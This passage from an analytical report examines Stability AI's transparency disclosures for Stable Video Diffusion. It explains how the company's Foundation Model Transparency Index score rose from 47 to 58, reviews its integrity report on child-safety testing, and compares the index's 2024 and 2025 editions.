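The company's annual integrity report is its fullest later account of testing and misuse. The figures in it cover child sexual abuse material across the company's models and services combined, so they don't show how SVD alone performed.

| Measure, April 2024 to April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Generative models tested for the ability to produce child abuse material | 100% |
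| Models in which the tests found a problem | 0% |
| Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | 13 |
| Reports from users about models producing such material | 0 |

The testers could not lawfully try to produce abuse material, so they used prompts with adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in. The company also worked with a British police unit on Stable Diffusion 3, an image model, before its release, and says the model could not generate abuse material. These accounts are more informative than the percentages on SVD's card because the company explains what it tested for and names one outside tester. But it doesn't say how many prompts it used or whether any included a starting photograph. SVD also came out months before the reporting period began.

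The 13 reports are relevant to the argument about supplied images. Stability AI says it may file several reports about one user, for instance after repeated attempts to upload an image, so the reports may involve fewer than 13 people. This example implies that some users do supply illegal images, and that the company finds out because its hosted services check uploads against a database of known abuse images. The company has no comparable way to detect what people do with downloaded weights, so the low number of reports doesn't measure misuse across all its models.

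No outside body checked these figures. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's review of the companies that made the 2024 commitments, lists Stability AI among those that supplied an existing report instead of answering a survey. Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not audit any company's information. Some companies that answered the survey also agreed to an analysis of which commitments they had yet to meet, but there is none for Stability AI.

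In April 2024, Stability AI committed to adding a child safety section to its model cards, but SVD's card had none in August 2026. The company may have meant the commitment to apply only to new models, though it has edited SVD's card since then.

Stability AI also promised to publish a transparency report every year from 2025. No second report has been found, although one covering the year to April 2026 would be due by now. The company's *Stable Safety* page mentions "our annual Transparency Report" but not a second edition. In February 2026 Stability AI announced that it had become a full member of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online.

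## How 47 points became 58

Stability AI's score rose by 11 points between October 2023 and May 2024 because it gained at least 17 points and lost at least six. The table compares SVD with Stable Diffusion 2, the image model that the Stanford team scored in 2023.

| Subdomain | Available | Stable Diffusion 2, 2023 | SVD, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Data labor | 7 | 1 | 7 | +6 |
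| Data access | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Compute | 7 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Methods | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Data mitigations | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Upstream** | **32** | **16** | **17** | **+1** |
| Model basics | 6 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Model access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Limitations and inference | 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Risks | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trustworthiness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
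| **Model** | **33** | **13** | **16** | **+3** |
| Distribution | 7 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Model behavior policy | 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| User interface | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| User data protection | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Model updates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Impact | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Documentation for developers | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| **Downstream** | **35** | **18** | **25** | **+7** |
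| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **58** | **+11** |

More than half of the net rise comes from data labor. In 2023 Stability AI scored in this subdomain only for disclosing its outside partners. In 2024 it also earned points for disclosing its use of workers and their employers, countries, wages, instructions and legal protections. The next largest gain on data labor among the eight companies in both editions was three points, by AI21 Labs. Without this subdomain, Stability AI's upstream score would have fallen from 15 to 10.

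The upstream losses are small but spread over four subdomains. On compute, the company gained the point for energy use but lost the points for training time and hardware ownership. It also lost the point for protecting privacy in the training data. The missing point on methods was probably for software frameworks or other dependencies, because the SVD technical paper covers the training stages and objectives.

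In the model domain, Stability AI gained the point for model size, which it had missed with Stable Diffusion 2. The other two gains were probably for the human comparisons in the technical paper and for the time the model takes to generate a clip. In the downstream domain, the company gained one point in each of five subdomains and two for its behavior policy, both from a single sentence. One of the downstream points was for explaining who can access usage data, which no developer had earned in 2023. According to the model card, only Stability AI and the people who maintain stablevideo.com have access.

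Stability AI made no progress on risks, model mitigations, trustworthiness or impact. It earned two points in each year across the 21 indicators in these four subdomains. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Stability AI and OpenAI did not improve on risks.

### A new model with closed data

Stability AI lost both data access points because the model being scored changed from one with public training data to one without, and no change in scoring procedure could have prevented this.

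This switch also accounts for much of the fall in the industry's average score for data access, from 20% to 7%. In 2023, only Hugging Face and Stability AI scored any points for data access. They had two each, or four of the 20 points available across ten companies. In 2024, the group behind StarCoder, which includes Hugging Face, scored the only two of the 28 points available across 14 companies. If Stability AI had kept its two points, the average would have been 14%. The rest of the fall comes from the larger number of companies.

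The new model helped the score elsewhere, because its technical paper gave the parameter count and the results of tests with human judges. But the company could have stated the size of Stable Diffusion 2 in one line, so the point for model size is weak evidence of which model was easier to document.

### Asking the companies

The scores of companies with the same flagship model in both editions give some idea of how much it mattered that the researchers now asked companies for answers instead of searching for them. AI21 Labs's total rose by 50 points with Jurassic-2, and OpenAI's rose by one with GPT-4. The new procedure could therefore add almost no points or half of the possible total for the same model, depending on how much a company chose to write.

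Another comparison comes from research on face recognition. Bommasani et al. describe how Raji and Buolamwini retested three commercial systems in 2018, a year after an audit had found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and also tested two systems that the audit had left out. The three had improved considerably, but the other two had disparities as large as those the audit had originally found. This suggests that public criticism led to the improvement.

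The transparency index doesn't show the same pattern. The six companies that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5 points, about one point less than the eight returning companies. If the first round of scores had pushed companies to become more open, the returning companies should have been well ahead. The newcomers could read the questions and the 2023 results in advance, so the index may have influenced them too. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the industry's rise in scores is that the researchers asked companies for answers and accepted new ones. Bommasani et al. say only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement.

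The chance to negotiate also matters. No figure is available for its effect in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' scores rose by 9.71 points on average after they saw their draft results and responded. In 2023, when companies could only dispute the researchers' reading of existing documents, those that objected gained 1.25 points on average. A rise of 11 points under the new procedure is therefore weak evidence that Stability AI had become more open in its ordinary work.

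### The new disclosures

The transparency report marks 25 of Stability AI's 100 answers as new, and 13 of them earned points. The other 45 points came from information that the scorers considered already public.

| | Stability AI | Average of 14 developers |
|---|---|---|
| New disclosures | 25 | 16.6 |
| Points from new disclosures | 13 | 14.2 |
| Share of new disclosures that scored | 52% | 86% |
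| Points from older information | 45 | 43.7 |

Stability AI disclosed more new information than the average developer but got fewer points for it. Several answers described earlier could explain this, such as the total in GPU-hours and the download figures.

The 13 points for new disclosures were not all gains, so subtracting them does not show that Stability AI would otherwise have scored 45, two fewer than in 2023. Of the 17 points gained, at least seven (six for labor and one for model size) have no "new" label. That leaves at most ten for the new disclosures, unless points also moved within a subdomain without changing its total. The remaining new points would then have gone to indicators that Stable Diffusion 2 had already satisfied. Carbon emissions are a likely example, because Stability AI had to publish a new figure for SVD to keep a point it already had.

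The scorers marked the labor answers as not new, which is doubtful. The researchers define information as new if a company adds it to its documentation in response to the index. The model card's statement that no explicit human labor went into preparing the training data is in the appendix, which Stability AI almost certainly added during the scoring. The scorers may have thought that the technical paper of November 2023 had already answered the labor questions. That would be a strange reading, because the paper describes workers who voted on videos, and the scoring rules give no credit for what a company only implies.

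If the six answers that depend on the denial of labor were new, the report contains 31 new disclosures, 19 of which scored, and only 39 points rest on older information. Stability AI would then be well above the average for points from new disclosures, and the whole rise would be tied even more closely to what the company wrote for the scorers in early 2024.

### From fourth of ten to seventh of fourteen

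Stability AI scored 47 in 2023, ten points above the average of 37. In 2024 it scored 58, equal to the average, and scores ranged from 33 to 85. The median was 57 and the standard deviation was 14, so the company would still have been in the middle group, which included nine of the 14 developers, if it had scored a few points higher or lower.

Stability AI gained 11 points, well below the average of 19 for the eight companies in both editions. It overtook OpenAI, which had been one point ahead, but AI21 Labs went from 25 points to 75 and passed both. Three of the six companies ahead of Stability AI (Aleph Alpha, IBM and Microsoft) were new to the index, so part of its fall in rank reflects stronger competition.

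Stability AI's earlier lead came from the upstream domain, where its margin over the average fell from about nine points in 2023 to about two in 2024 because other developers had started to disclose their computing power and data labor. It was also about two points above average downstream, but four below in the model domain, where its results on risks and safety measures lowered its score.

### Was SVD the flagship?

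In 2024, the researchers let companies choose their own flagship models and advised them to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its impact on society.

SVD fits this guidance only in part. It was Stability AI's first video model, and the company could reasonably call it its most advanced work. It also took a lot of compute to train, about 200,000 GPU-hours, but without comparable figures for the company's other models, this doesn't show that it took the most. The case for its impact is weak. By February 2024, SVD had been out for three months, the free version was still for non-commercial use only, and Stability AI was far better known for its image generators.

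Bommasani et al. admit that a company could raise its score by choosing its most transparent model. They add that they don't know enough about the companies' operations to check whether a chosen model is the most significant one.

There is little sign that Stability AI did this. If it had chosen Stable Diffusion 2, as OpenAI chose GPT-4, it could have kept the six points that it lost and written equivalent answers for the 17 that it gained, for a total of up to 64. SVD lost points on data access in particular, so a company that cared only about its score would have had good reason to avoid it. Another Stability AI model might still have scored lower than SVD.

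### Criticisms of the index

*A New Stanford Index to Assess the Transparency of Leading AI Models*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the index's yes/no format. The format leaves no room for partial answers, and each question is worth one point, so very different disclosures count equally. Stability AI gained six points by saying it used no human labor and lost only two by closing its training data. A researcher checking for copyrighted films or private footage would surely prefer the data to the labor answers. The Stanford team publishes the answers and the scores for each subdomain, so readers can apply their own weights, but most news coverage repeats the total.

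A more basic objection is that companies can treat transparency as a game or use it to distract from their conduct, which critics call "transparency-washing". Bommasani et al. accept both points. They say transparency does not solve everything, but think it helps when outside experts, independent auditors and affected communities can act on the information. The SVD appendix supports both sides. Some of its sentences seem to be there only to satisfy an indicator, but it also gives the evaluators' hourly pay and the electricity used in training, which few developers disclose.

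Some of the questions are also much harder for developers that release open weights, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Even so, the median open developer in 2024 scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one overall and did equally well downstream. Open developers did score lower in narrower areas, such as usage policies and safety measures in the model. Stability AI got around some of this disadvantage by describing how it ran its own website.

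The index covers only companies, so it leaves out the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, two non-profit developers that Bommasani et al. themselves describe as often leading in transparency. Wan and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that such organizations naturally behave differently from for-profit businesses. That is a fair reason for a comparison of companies, but it means Stability AI's "average" score is average only among commercial developers, several of which disclose very little.

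### The 2025 edition

Wan and colleagues addressed some of the criticism in the third edition, published in December 2025, by changing the indicators. They kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. They acknowledge that earlier editions had awarded points for disclosures that were not useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The average score fell to 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

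The fall from 58 to about 41 partly reflects different and often harder questions, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Stability AI has no score in this edition. It was among the 23 companies that the researchers contacted in late April 2025, and it did not respond. Seven companies submitted reports, half as many as the year before. The researchers also compiled reports on six companies that had not submitted any, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, which they chose for their importance to the field. They included Midjourney to represent image models but did not select Stability AI.

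Stability AI still published an integrity report, but it decided for itself what to include, so the contents can't be compared with its competitors' answers.

Many of the SVD answers that earned points in 2024 would earn fewer under the 2025 questions:

| SVD answer in 2024 | Closest questions in 2025 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven points for data labor, six of them from a denial | Sources of human-made data; instructions; workers' pay, location and protections | At most three points |
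| Six points for basic facts about the model | All basic properties in one question; detailed architecture in another | At most two points |
| Three points for behavior policy, from one sentence | Permitted and prohibited behavior; intended style of response; system prompt; intermediate reasoning | At most one point from that sentence |
| One point for citing download figures | Five main outside products that use the model | No point |
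| Enforcement of the usage policy on stablevideo.com | Enforcement methods; enforcement statistics | A point for methods only |
| Time to generate a clip on one A100 | Time and computation for a stated task on stated hardware | Probably a point |

These results are estimates, because a score also depends on the detailed notes for each indicator and on any negotiation. In the first three rows alone, 16 points would fall to six at most.

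Most answers that failed in 2024 would also fail under the 2025 questions. Those questions ask for the five largest public datasets used in training, the name of any web crawler, and how site owners can opt out of it. Stability AI discloses none of this for SVD. The 2025 questions also ask which outside organizations tested the model before its release, and the company doesn't name its red-teamers.

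The new questions would suit SVD better in a few places. There are now separate points for the sources and purpose of synthetic data, and the technical paper explains how software wrote captions for the training clips. Wan and colleagues also give credit to a developer that doesn't have a piece of information but names the party that does. For example, if Stability AI had rented its chips and didn't know their water use, it could have earned that point by saying so and naming the cloud provider.
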